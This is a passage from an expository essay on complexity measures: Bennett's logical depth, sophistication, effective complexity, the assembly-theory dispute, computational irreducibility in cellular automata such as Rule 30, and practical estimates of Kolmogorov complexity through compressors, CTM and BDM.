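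This result depends on a prior that ignores running time. Under the speed prior S_Kt, the slow program loses 60 bits for its longer running time, so S_Kt favours the quick origin by about 1,000 to 1. S_Fast, which counts program length twice, still favours the slow program by 2^40 to 1. All three priors favour a long history if s is in the thousands, because even a history of 10^120 steps, Lloyd's estimate for the whole observable universe, loses only about 400 bits under S_Kt.

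The argument also assumes that a computable process produced the object, perhaps with some random inputs, and that random programs are a fair sample of such processes. Bennett calls them "a fairly-weighted microcosm of all causal or logical processes" that could have led to the object.

Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, imagine a walker who finds a million binary digits of pi carved on a tree trunk. Chance would produce them with probability 2^-1,000,000, so the walker should conclude that someone, or some mechanism, computed them. The digits are very strong evidence of a computation but weaker evidence of a long one, because pi is at most modestly deep.

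### The flask and thermal equilibrium

Bennett's best-known physical example is a flask of sterile nutrient solution. If a single bacterium gets in, the flask soon fills with bacteria. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the same change without the first bacterium, because the culture has less free energy (energy available to do work) than the nutrient, yet bacteria do not appear in a sterile flask. The slow growth law explains this if the nutrient is shallow and bacteria are deep, since a fast process is then very unlikely to turn the nutrient into bacteria.

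The flask also shows that depth differs from the usual thermodynamic quantities. Adding one bacterium hardly changes the free energy but greatly increases the depth. As the bacterium multiplies, the free energy falls a great deal, but the depth hardly changes because a short program can copy one bacterium many times.

A body at thermal equilibrium is shallow because its state does not depend on its history. At a typical temperature and pressure, only one phase of a material is stable, and the material settles into it from any starting point. A program can therefore reproduce a typical state from the few numbers that define the phase, using random bits to sample the particles' positions. These bits make up nearly all of the program and cannot be compressed, so the state is shallow if the sampling is fast. Bennett leaves open whether some unusual equilibrium systems, such as quasicrystals,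 could have lowest-energy states that take a lot of computation to find.

Systems with energy steadily flowing through them need not settle into one phase, and they can use that energy to correct errors. An error turns one stored state into many possible ones, and correcting it requires mapping them back to one and expelling heat. The Earth preserves records in this way, but being far from equilibrium does not guarantee that a system will. The Sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but its turbulent gas probably soon erases details such as the positions of old sunspots. Bennett asks whether Jupiter's Great Red Spot contains any evidence of its history, or whether today's spot is no different in kind from that of a century ago.

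The number of states a physical system can take limits how deep it can become. A system of N parts with two states each has only 2^N states, so if it is deterministic, it must start repeating within 2^N steps. No state it reaches can have a depth much greater than 2^N. No one knows whether any system gets near this limit. If P equals PSPACE, a shortcut exists for every such long process, but if secure pseudorandom generators exist, some systems can produce exponentially deep states.

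Bennett considered a measure that would be easier to apply, the amount of information that distant parts of an object share, but it is poor evidence of a long history. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal share at least a hundred million bits, mostly because they carry the same genome with the same historical accidents. Yet breaking glass with a hammer also instantly creates a huge amount of shared information between the matching surfaces.

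### Where the inference fails

A deep object can appear quickly if it is a copy. A press prints a book in seconds, and the carving on the tree may be a day old. Neither case violates the slow growth law, because both processes started from something already deep. Depth is therefore evidence about the history of the pattern, not of the particular copy, and it does not show where that history took place. Bennett once picked up the pull-tab of a beer can and argued that the tab had made the ground beneath it nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the can.

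Two shallow objects can also provide evidence of a long history together that neither provides alone. Let x be a deep string, let r be a string of coin flips of the same length, and let y have a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. Both r and y look like noise, and each is almost certainly shallow. But comparing them quickly recovers x, so the pair is deep.

A deep object is evidence of a long history, but a long history can also leave a shallow object, so shallowness is not evidence of a short history. Old rocks often contain isotopes that reveal their age, but the rocks are not deep if a computer can quickly reproduce the ageing. A program may calculate for years and then print a thousand zeros, which a much faster program could have printed. Bacteria are probably still deep just after they die, but become shallow once they have decayed into carbon dioxide, water and other simple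 products.

Thermodynamic depth, which Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed in 1988, avoids this problem by measuring the entropy that an object's actual history produced. An igneous rock would have a large thermodynamic depth. But calculating it requires already knowing the object's history, so it cannot help anyone infer that history.

The most serious practical difficulty is that nobody can measure the depth of a fossil or a bacterium. Proving that a string is deep requires running every program up to the time limit and finding a shorter description of each program that prints the string, which takes exponential time. Proving that it is shallow requires showing that some fast program that prints it cannot be compressed, which is impossible in general. For a known process, such as a simulation with given rules, the slow growth law gives an upper limit on the depth of typical results. Lower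 limits are much harder to establish, because they require showing that no equally simple cause could have had the same effect sooner. The claim that living things are deep is therefore still a plausible conjecture.

### Sophistication and effective complexity

*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organised things may have low depth and high K, because their organisation lies in the content of a long description, not in the computation needed to expand it. Two other measures are meant to count that content directly, by splitting an object's description into its regularities and its random details.

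Sophistication uses a program p for the regularities and a string d for the details. The program must halt on every input, and running it on d must print x. The sophistication of x at significance level c is

soph_c(x) = min { length(p) : p prints x from some d, and length(p) + length(d) ≤ K(x) + c }

Sophistication is tiny for a million coin flips, because p can be a short program that copies its input and d can be the flips themselves. It is also tiny for a million zeros. Both values are right, but the digits of pi and the output of Rule 30 have low sophistication too. Let d be the shortest program for x, and let p run any program it receives for at most T steps. This p always halts, and it is short if T is easy to describe. A limit such as 10^13 steps takes few bits to write down, so sophistication cannot distinguish between strings that practical programs produce.

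The same construction explains half of the theorem in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that equates the two measures when time is rescaled by the busy beaver function. If x has a nearly shortest program, and a short program can compute a limit on that program's running time, then x has low sophistication. For the other half, suppose x has a short p. A program can run p on every input of the same length as d and record the longest running time. This gives an easily described limit on the time needed to print x. Sophistication can also be very unstable, since for infinitely many strings, raising c by a multiple of log c reduces it by at least three quarters of the string's length.

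The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity, which describes an object's regularities by a probability distribution. In an interview on Web of Stories, Gell-Mann relates it to what people mean when they call a novel's plot complex, which is that its regularities take a long time to describe. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) made the definition precise in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. They require that the length of the shortest program for a distribution, plus the distribution's entropy, exceed K(x) by at most a fixed tolerance. The string x must also be typical of the distribution, meaning that its probability is not much smaller than that of the usual outcomes. The effective complexity of x is the length of the shortest program for any distribution that meets both conditions.

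For a million coin flips, the uniform distribution over all million-bit strings meets these conditions. Its entropy is a million bits, and its program needs only the length of the string, which takes about 20 bits plus smaller terms. Ay and colleagues also prove that some n-bit strings have an effective complexity close to n, but these strings must be extraordinarily deep. Apart from constants and a technical condition on x, the threshold for effective complexity is the number of bits needed to write down K(x), or about 20 for a typical million-bit string. If the effective complexity of x is above this threshold, the depth of x exceeds any simple computable function of K(x), even a tower of exponents. Strings below the threshold can have a depth as small as their length.

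The proof uses the uniform distribution over all strings that programs of about K(x) bits print within a given time. If x is one of these strings, it is typical of the distribution, which has a short description. Anything with a nearly shortest program that finishes within 10^120 steps, including a genome, therefore has very low effective complexity, which does not fit well with what Gell-Mann meant by complexity.

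Effective complexity is more useful when the allowed distributions are restricted. Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested limiting how long a distribution may take to compute. A tight limit excludes the distribution used in the proof, because finding its members requires running exponentially many programs. They also let the observer decide which properties of the object count as regularities. Either change can raise the effective complexity of a genome, but the result depends on the chosen limit or the observer's judgement.

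### Assembly theory

Assembly theory is the best-known attempt to infer history from something a laboratory can measure. The chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed it to look for signs of life. Its central quantity, the assembly index, is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when any piece already built can be reused. The string zbzbzc has an index of 4, since we can join z and b, join two copies of zb, add z, and then add c. The string zzzbbc has the same letters but an index of 5, because it has fewer useful repeats.

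The theory combines the index with the number of copies. For a sample of N objects, in which type i has index a_i and occurs n_i times, the "assembly" is

A = sum over all types of e^(a_i) × (n_i − 1) / N

A single copy adds nothing, because chance can produce one complicated object. Many identical copies of an object with a high index are supposed to require selection, broadly defined to include biological evolution.

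Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, applied the index to molecules, with chemical bonds as the basic parts. In their model of undirected chemistry, the chance of forming a particular molecule with an index between 15 and 20 was about one in 10^23. To estimate the index without knowing a molecule's structure, they used a mass spectrometer, which can break molecules apart and sort the fragments by mass. A molecule with a higher index should give more kinds of fragment. For more than 100 known molecules, the number of peaks in the spectrum had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index.

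The team applied this relationship to samples that included bacteria, yeast, beer, coal, minerals, a meteorite and mixtures from origin-of-life experiments. Only samples from living things exceeded an index of about 15. Some biological samples, including bay sediment and some of the whisky, scored lower, so a low value does not rule out life.

A high assembly index does not prove a biological origin either. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* reports calculated values of up to 21 for molecule-like clusters in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, which form without life. These clusters are counterexamples to the claim that an index of 15 or more is an unambiguous sign of life, though that threshold may still be useful for ordinary organic molecules.

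The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues raise a different objection, that the index is a familiar compression measure under a new name. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2024) argues that the index equals the size of the smallest grammar for an object, a set of rules that builds the whole from reusable parts. The paper places the index in the same family as the LZ methods used in ZIP files and argues that Shannon entropy limits what it can compress. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy and Rendered Redundant* (Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues, 2024) adds that the index is a special case of the group's own block decomposition method, which estimates K. It also reports that LZW, a standard compressor, has a correlation of 0.874 with the molecular index and separates organic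 from inorganic compounds at least as well as the index does.

In *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) reply that the assembly index differs from all of these measures. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc have different indices but identical letter counts, so they have the same entropy and the same length under Huffman coding, which gives common letters shorter codes. With a single repeated letter, 20 joining steps produce a string of about a million letters, while 20 steps of LZW cover only 210. They also prove that computing the index of a string is NP-complete, whereas LZW and Huffman coding are fast.

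Both sides are partly right about the mathematics. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) proves that the index of a string equals the size of its smallest grammar, and that computing it is NP-complete. The index is therefore a known measure of optimal compression, as Zenil's group says, but it is not LZW. Kempes and colleagues accept that the index may match some optimal compression method, but say this would not undermine the theory because the index is meant to represent a physical property.

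NP-completeness has no bearing on the practical question of whether the index identifies life better than simpler measures do. Ozelim and colleagues attribute the 2021 separation entirely to molecular size. Marshall and colleagues had limited the effect of size by studying mainly ions with a mass-to-charge ratio between 300 and 500, but size still varies within that range. Data from Cronin's own group partly support the objection. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (2026), Rutter, Sharma and colleagues found that the number of bonds accounts for 64 to 74 per cent of the variation in the index across three databases, on a logarithmic scale. They trained a model to predict the index from the simpler spectra that planned missions to Titan and Europa would collect, but they still use the earlier threshold of about 15 to interpret the index.

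Assembly theory also differs from logical depth, because its assembly index measures how little an object repeats itself and does not depend on running time. A million zeros have an assembly index of about two dozen. The index of a million coin flips is in the tens of thousands, and pi, Rule 30 and the cipher's output should have similar values, since they appear to contain no more long repeats than coin flips do.

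Kempes and colleagues defend this with the example of a polymer whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can compute the digits, but before life began there was no computer to run it, so the polymer would have had to form unit by unit like any random chain. This is a fair criticism of Bennett's premise that random programs are a good sample of physical processes, but it is much weaker for a world that already contains computers, or people who carve digits on trees.

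Bennett's example of a soup of random DNA, copied many times by enzymes, shows the opposite weakness of assembly theory. The soup would contain many identical molecules with a high assembly index, although their sequences are meaningless and shallow. Someone applying the theory would correctly infer that something living or made by life had been at work, but only the enzymes have a long history.

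## Computational irreducibility: when a system can only be predicted by simulating it

A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its state after n steps substantially faster than working through the steps. Logical depth, by contrast, is a property of a finished object. A fast shortcut for Rule 30 would make the fifth test string shallow, but it would lower the string's Levin complexity (Kt) by at most 20 bits.

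Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s, after he studied the simplest programs he could think of and found that some produced patterns he could not predict.

### Elementary cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all change at once at each step. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a rule is a list of eight new colours, and there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers the rules by writing 1 for black and 0 for white, listing the new colours for 111, 110 and so on down to 000, and reading the list as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110, Rule 90 is 01011010 and Rule 110 is 01101110.

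Wolfram sorted the rules by eye into four classes. Class 1 rules settle into a fixed state, and class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules produce patterns that look random, and class 4 rules produce local structures that move and collide in complicated ways. He conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. He also argued that irreducible systems are common in nature, which would explain why physicists have no formulas for so much of what they see.

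The table shows how the work grows with n for some rules run from a single black cell. The first three rows follow the classification in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, by Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye.

| Rule | Pattern | Simulating n rows | Finding row n directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The cell stays where it is | order n | constant |
| 2 | The cell moves one place per row | order n | order n |
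| 90 and 158 | Regular triangles | order n^2 | order n |
| 30 | Irregular | order n^2 | slightly less than n^2 by the best known general method |

### A shortcut for Rule 90, and none for Rule 30

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black and the even numbers in white. Each number is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd if and only if exactly one of them is odd. The colour of a cell in row n therefore depends on the parity of the binomial coefficient "n choose k", where k gives the cell's place in the row.

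This parity is easy to find without computing the coefficient, which is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary position where k does. For example, row 6 of Pascal's triangle is 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1. In binary, 6 is 110, and the odd entries are at k = 000, 010, 100 and 110. Finding the value of a cell in row one million this way means comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, while simulation takes about 10^12 cell updates.

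Rule 90 also has a shortcut from any other starting row. After 2 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells two places to its left and right was black at the start. After 4 steps, the same holds for the cells four places away, and so on for every power of 2. One million is the sum of seven powers of 2, so seven of these jumps cover a million steps, and a cell's colour at the end depends on only 128 of the starting cells.

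With 1 for black and 0 for white, the new colour under Rule 30 is

left + centre + right + (centre × right), keeping only whether the total is odd or even

Without the product, Rule 30 would be Rule 150, which has a shortcut much like Rule 90's. Rules 90 and 150 only add, so you can follow each black starting cell separately and add up the resulting patterns. This method fails for Rule 30 because the product makes the patterns interact.

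*Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) shows that the simulation of any one-dimensional automaton can be sped up modestly. The program first builds a table that gives, for every possible stretch of 2k + 1 cells, the colour of the middle cell k steps later, and then jumps k rows at a time. The table quadruples in size with each extra step, so the best k for n rows grows only as log n, and the total work falls from order n^2 to order n^2 / log n. For a million rows, the best k is about 14.

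On real computers, the table method is slower than packing many cells into each memory word and updating them together. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a table for 27 steps would fill 4.5 petabytes and overtake the packed version after about 60 years. The table method is hardly the kind of shortcut Wolfram ruled out, because packing also saves a factor of about log n while still producing every row.

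### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. *Rule 30*, a page by the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, still listed all three as open in October 2026.

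Wolfram reported that the centre column does not start to repeat within its first billion steps. Erica Jen had already proved that at most one column of a Rule 30 pattern can eventually repeat if the pattern starts from finitely many black cells, but she did not prove whether the centre column is that exception. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) ruled out the simplest case, in which the column eventually stays one colour. The centre could stay white forever only if infinitely many cells to its left were black, and a finite start never produces that many. The same paper implies that a run of one colour beginning in row t of the prize pattern lasts at most t + 2 rows. It is still unknown whether the column could end up alternating between black and white.

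The second question is easy to answer for a different starting row. If fair coin flips decide the colours of the starting cells, every later cell is black with probability exactly one half, because changing the colour of the starting cell t places to the left of the centre always changes the colour of the centre cell at step t. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) includes this result. It doesn't apply to a row that starts with a single black cell, since nothing there is random.

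On the third question, researchers have ruled out only some very simple methods. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the binary digits of n, lowest first, and then output the nth cell. Small machines of this kind can generate many sequences based on the parity of binomial coefficients, but one for Rule 30's centre column would need at least 8,191 states. This result does not rule out larger machines or methods that use more memory as n grows.

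Even a proof that computing the nth cell takes at least n steps would not establish irreducibility, because a method that took n^1.5 steps would be consistent with that bound and still be a thousand times faster than simulation at a million rows.

### Why a definition is hard to write down

A definition of computational irreducibility has to ignore constant factors in running time. If it required that no program find a process's nth state faster than simulation does, no process would qualify, because a Turing machine can almost always be made faster by a constant factor. If a machine takes f(n) steps, then for any positive ε another machine does the same job in εf(n) + n steps. The faster machine treats a long block of the original's symbols as one symbol of a larger alphabet, so each of its steps covers many of the original's.

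A table of answers causes a different problem, because for any particular n, some program contains the nth state and prints it. The definition must therefore require a single program that works for every n. Even that program could store the first billion answers, so the definition must also be based on how the running time grows with n.

Wolfram's original wording, that one must pass through all the earlier states, is too strict if taken literally. A program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped and swap them back at the end. It would do all the same work without ever producing most of the true rows.

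Zwirn and Delahaye also considered defining irreducibility by the logical depth of the states. But this definition would miss hard-to-compute functions with yes-or-no answers, because a single bit is never deep. It also allows a different short program for each n, when a shortcut has to be one program that works for every n.

### The Zwirn–Delahaye definition

Their definition applies to any computable function f of a whole number, such as the function that takes n to row n of an automaton. It has three parts:

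1. An enumerating machine for f writes down f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n).
2. A machine approximates an enumerating machine if it writes down intermediate results r_1, r_2, ..., r_n in order, and one fixed program P can quickly turn each r_i into f(i).
3. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it works through such an approximation.

The definition allows f(n) to be computed in a different way, provided that the computation produces something close to each of the earlier values. How close depends on how much time P may take. In the 2011 version, P's time must be negligible compared with the average time the fastest enumerating machine spends on each value. For Rule 30 that average is of order n, so P would not even have time to swap the colours of a whole row. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) uses a looser limit of order T(n)/n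 steps, where T(n) is the time the fastest machine of any kind needs to compute f(n).

Zwirn and Delahaye's main theorem is that if f is irreducible, no machine computes it faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. The proof with the looser limit starts from any machine M that computes f. Because f is irreducible, M writes down r_1 to r_n along the way. We can turn M into an enumerating machine by pausing it each time one of these values appears, using P to work out f(i), writing f(i) down and letting M continue. The n conversions together take at most the order of T(n) steps, which is no more than the order of M's own running time, so this enumerating machine is as fast as M up to a constant factor.

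The theorem makes Wolfram's intuition precise, but it doesn't show that any irreducible function exists. The 2011 paper lists some candidates: the powers of 2 written in decimal, the factorials, the nth prime, the logistic map (a simple equation from chaos theory), Rule 30 and Rule 110. Known algorithms rule out the first three. An enumerating machine for the powers of 2 would have to write about 1.5 × 10^11 digits on its way to 2^1,000,000, but that number can be computed with about twenty squarings and a few doublings. Fast multiplication gives a similar saving for factorials. Some methods count the primes below x in about x^(2/3) steps without listing them, and a search using such a method finds the nth prime.

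In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) acknowledges part of this problem. A machine can compute 3^(2n) as 3^n × 3^n and skip most of the powers in between, and it can multiply the factors of a factorial in any order. By 2023 he described whether any computationally irreducible function exists as an open mathematical problem.

### Undecidability, parallel computing and chaos

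Rule 110 is the usual example of an irreducible automaton because Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) shows that universality can arise from rules that each soon freeze or oscillate when used alone. Applying Rules 36, 37 and 5 to every third cell in turn reproduces Rule 110 exactly.

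Computational irreducibility is different from undecidability. Rule 110 is universal, which makes some questions about it undecidable. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. That question has no time limit, whereas irreducibility is about how much computation it takes to reach a definite step. Anyone can find row n of Rule 110 by running it for n steps. Every cell of Rule 30's centre column is also computable, but the column could still be irreducible.

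Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, use the words for the two properties interchangeably "for lack of a better choice", and in a shorter paper they call Rule 110 the only elementary automaton proven to be irreducible. That conclusion does not follow under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, which concerns one process from one starting point. Wolfram reported in 2002 that Rule 110, started from a single black cell, looks irregular for 2,780 steps and then settles into behaviour that repeats every 240 steps. A program that stores the irregular part can therefore compute any later row without simulating the steps before it.

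Universality limits how much time a general shortcut can save. The time hierarchy theorem states that machines can solve more problems when given more time. It implies that no machine can speed up a universal Turing machine on all its programs by more than about a factor of (log n)^2. Rule 110 can imitate Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown, so no method can predict it from every starting row in roughly log n steps, as is possible for a cell of Rule 90. A method that takes n^1.5 steps instead of n^2 could still exist.

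Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest polynomial-time problems to split among many processors. Unless every polynomial-time problem can be split up very efficiently, even an enormous number of processors could not predict n steps of Rule 110 in time close to log n. This limits parallel computing, but a single processor might still have a shortcut. P-completeness also describes how difficulty grows over all inputs. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, point out that one can ask about irreducibility for a machine with a single fixed input, which has no such complexity class.

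A chaotic system is hard to predict because tiny errors in measuring its starting state grow quickly, whereas irreducibility would remain even if the starting state were known exactly. Rule 90 is very sensitive to its starting row, since changing one cell makes a difference that spreads outward by one cell per step forever, but it still has an excellent shortcut. The logistic map replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step, and errors roughly double each time. It also has an exact formula. If the starting value is the square of sin θ, the value after n steps is the square of sin(2^n θ), so someone who knows θ precisely enough can compute the nth value directly.

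### Predicting a blurred version

A forecaster rarely needs every detail of a system. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether cellular automata that seem irreducible become predictable when described in less detail. They group the cells into blocks of N and work out how each block changes over N steps, which depends only on the block and its two neighbours. They then choose a projection, a rule that replaces each block with a single symbol, discarding information. The projection works if the symbols of a block and its two neighbours always determine the block's next symbol. The symbols then form a cellular automaton of their own, which one can run without knowing the discarded details.

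Rule 146, which looks random, is a good example. We can replace each block of three cells with a 1 if all three are black and with a 0 otherwise. Three steps of Rule 146 leave a block completely black only if that block and both its neighbours were completely black beforehand. The symbols therefore follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Solid black regions shrink steadily from both ends, so their future is easy to calculate.

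Israeli and Goldenfeld found a projection for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants obtained by mirroring the rule or swapping the colours. They did not know whether the method cannot work on those rules or the search had run out of computing power, since the number of possible projections grows very quickly with the block size N. In their longer paper, they argue that almost every automaton has a projection at a large enough scale, because the rules that govern large blocks must be simple.

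The figure of 240 overstates how much becomes predictable, because some projections discard very little and others discard almost everything. One projection for Rule 110 reduces the 64 possible six-cell blocks to 63 symbols, which leaves nearly all the original difficulty. Another marks the five-cell block 01010 and treats all other blocks alike. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so no marked blocks remain after one step of the new automaton, and the projection correctly predicts only that this pattern will never return. Even for Rule 146, the projection describes only solid black regions, which soon disappear when the starting cells are random.

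### Hashlife

Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm predicts the Game of Life exactly and gets its speed from repetition. In the Game of Life, a dead cell on a square grid comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell survives if it has two or three. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so an 8-by-8 block determines its central 4-by-4 square two steps later, a 16-by-16 block determines its central 8-by-8 square four steps later, and so on. Hashlife stores each block with its future centre, and builds the results for large blocks from those for smaller ones. When a block appears again anywhere in space or time, the program looks up the stored result.

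On a regular pattern, such as a "glider gun" that emits the same moving shape every 30 steps, nearly all blocks are repeats, and each doubling of the block size doubles how far the program can jump. On irregular patterns, new blocks keep appearing and the stored ones rarely help. Natal and Al-saadi note that Hashlife performs poorly on chaotic structures for this reason. The Game of Life is universal, like Rule 110, which shows that a universal system can have enormous shortcuts from many starting patterns.

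*From Grind to Grasp* treats Hashlife's stored blocks as products of earlier work that reduce the work needed later. If a program starts without these blocks and has to compute them, that time counts towards its total running time.

### Does irreducibility depend on the level of description?

The physicist Didier Sornette considers Wolfram's message misleading. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that a system can be hopelessly complicated at one scale and simple at another. The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but the air's pressure, volume and temperature follow the ideal gas law. On this view, irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the right variables.

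Zwirn had answered a similar argument in 2013. Forecasts from a blurred description leave out the small-scale details, and some automata, including Rule 30, seem to have no useful blurred description. The gas law gives the pressure in the room but not the position of any molecule in an hour's time. Sornette's point is a good reason not to infer from irreducibility that science can't predict complex systems. It does not refute Wolfram's claim about exact states, and it does not guarantee a simple law for whatever quantity someone needs. Rule 30's prize questions concern a single cell in each row, so there is nothing to average over.

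Another objection is that a process can look irreducible without being so. Zwirn describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with an easy shortcut and rewrote it in an equivalent form that appeared to have none. If translating between the two forms is quick, the shortcut still exists in the second form but is hard to see, so the example does not show that irreducibility itself depends on notation. According to Zenil and colleagues, Wolfram does not seem to say whether irreducible processes have no shortcut or only no known one. They think his principle can be read in the second sense.

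No one has proved that any physical system is computationally irreducible. A proof would require a mathematical model known to be irreducible, which nobody has established even for a cellular automaton, and evidence that the model matches the physical system closely enough for the result to carry over. The case for irreducibility in nature therefore rests on failed searches for shortcuts, but a system can behave irregularly for a long time and then become easy to predict. Langton's ant is a simulated insect that walks on a grid, turning left or right according to the colour of each square and then changing that colour. Starting on a blank grid, it wanders without any obvious pattern for about 10,000 steps, then begins repeating a 104-step pattern that moves it along a straight path, so its position at any later time can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

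## Estimating algorithmic complexity in practice, and the dispute over it

The estimates of K for the five test strings came from programs that people already knew how to write. Nobody has such a program for a stretch of DNA or a record of an animal's movements, and a blind search for one takes exponential time. Scientists therefore estimate K by other means, mainly file compressors and tables built by running trillions of tiny Turing machines. Hector Zenil is the main advocate of the tables. Paul Vitányi, co-author of a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, is a prominent critic.

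### File compressors

A compressor such as gzip combines LZ77 pointers with shorter codes for common symbols. The compressed file and the decompression program together print the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on K.

For most of the test strings, this bound is far above K. Gzip shrinks a million zeros to about a thousand bits, but it leaves the digits of pi, the Rule 30 column and the cipher's output at about a million bits each, the same as the coin flips. Those three strings have short programs but no long repeats, and a compressor like gzip works almost entirely by finding repeats.

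Compressors are also of little use for short strings, because their headers and fixed codes take up more space than compression saves. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (Zenil, 2020) reports that compressors sort the 4,096 strings of 12 bits into only two to four groups, and that strings must be at least about 1,000 bits long for useful results.

### The coding theorem method

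The coding theorem method (CTM) was designed for short strings. By the coding theorem, K(x) equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random program prints x, up to a constant. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2014), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, estimated this probability by brute force:

1. List every Turing machine with two symbols and five states. A machine needs one instruction for each of the ten combinations of state and symbol, and there are 22 possible instructions, so there are 22^10 machines, or about 26.6 trillion.
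2. Start each machine on a blank tape and run it for up to 500 steps.
3. If it halts, take the stretch of tape that its head has visited as its output.
4. For each string s, count the machines that output it and calculate

CTM(s) = −log2 (machines that output s / machines that halt)

For example, 17.5 per cent of the halting machines output the single digit 1, so its CTM value is 2.5. The string 0000 is the output of 0.41 per cent, so its value is 7.9.

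The table shows how quickly the computation required grows. The researchers ran only about a third of the largest set because they skipped mirror images and some machines with obvious behaviour. The computing times come from *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016).

| States | Machines | Machines run | Step limit | Processor time |
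|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 7,529,536 | 2,151,296 | 21 | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 3.7 × 10^9 | 107 | 4 hours |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 500 | 450 days |

The five-state machines produced 99,608 different strings of up to 49 bits. These include every string of up to 11 bits and every 12-bit string except 000110100111 and its complement, 111001011000.

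The step limits for two, three and four states are the busy beaver values, so a machine that passes the limit will never halt. In 2014 nobody had proved the five-state value, and the 500-step limit was an informed guess. To check it, Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran a large sample of machines for up to 5,000 steps. Only 50 of them halted between steps 500 and 5,000, and about 1.5 billion were still running at the end.

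The 2024 proof of the five-state busy beaver value, about 47 million steps, makes an exact table possible in principle. Researchers could also settle whether any five-state machine prints the two missing strings. The values for common strings would hardly change, since few machines halt late. The proof does not help with six states. There are about 9.5 × 10^16 six-state machines, and running them all at the old speed and step limit would take roughly 4,700 processor-years. Some also run for far longer than any computer could follow before they halt.

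CTM values are better for ranking strings than for estimating program lengths in bits. Every five-state machine takes about 45 bits to write down, so the values differ only because the machines produce some strings more often than others. The string 010101010101 has a value of 27 and the most complex 12-bit strings have values of about 37, though all are only 12 bits long. Soler-Toscano and colleagues found only 212 strings with values below their lengths. They suggest subtracting a constant from every value, which preserves the ranking.

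The step limit also makes CTM a time-limited measure. It resembles the prior Q^t on very small machines, and a machine that halts after 5 steps counts the same as one that halts after 499. As with other time-limited measures, the usual coding theorem does not automatically apply.

### From short strings to long ones

The block decomposition method (BDM) extends CTM to longer objects. It cuts a string into blocks that are short enough to be in the table. If x_i is the ith distinct block and n_i is the number of times it occurs, then

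BDM = sum of CTM(x_i) + log2(n_i), over all distinct blocks

Suppose a string of 12,000 bits consists of the block 010101010101 repeated 1,000 times. The block's CTM value is 26.99 and log2(1,000) is 9.97, so the string's BDM value is their sum, 36.96. Adding the CTM value once for each copy would give 26,990. BDM uses the logarithm because a program needs to contain the block only once, along with the number of repeats.

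BDM ignores the order of the blocks. Suppose a string contains 500 copies of 010101010101 and 500 copies of 011010011001, and the second block has a CTM value of 33.13. The string's BDM value is about 78, whether the blocks are grouped by kind or shuffled at random. But describing the random order alone takes about 995 bits, so BDM is far below K for nearly all shuffled strings. Zenil and colleagues include a correction for the number of possible arrangements in their theorem relating BDM to K, but not in BDM itself.

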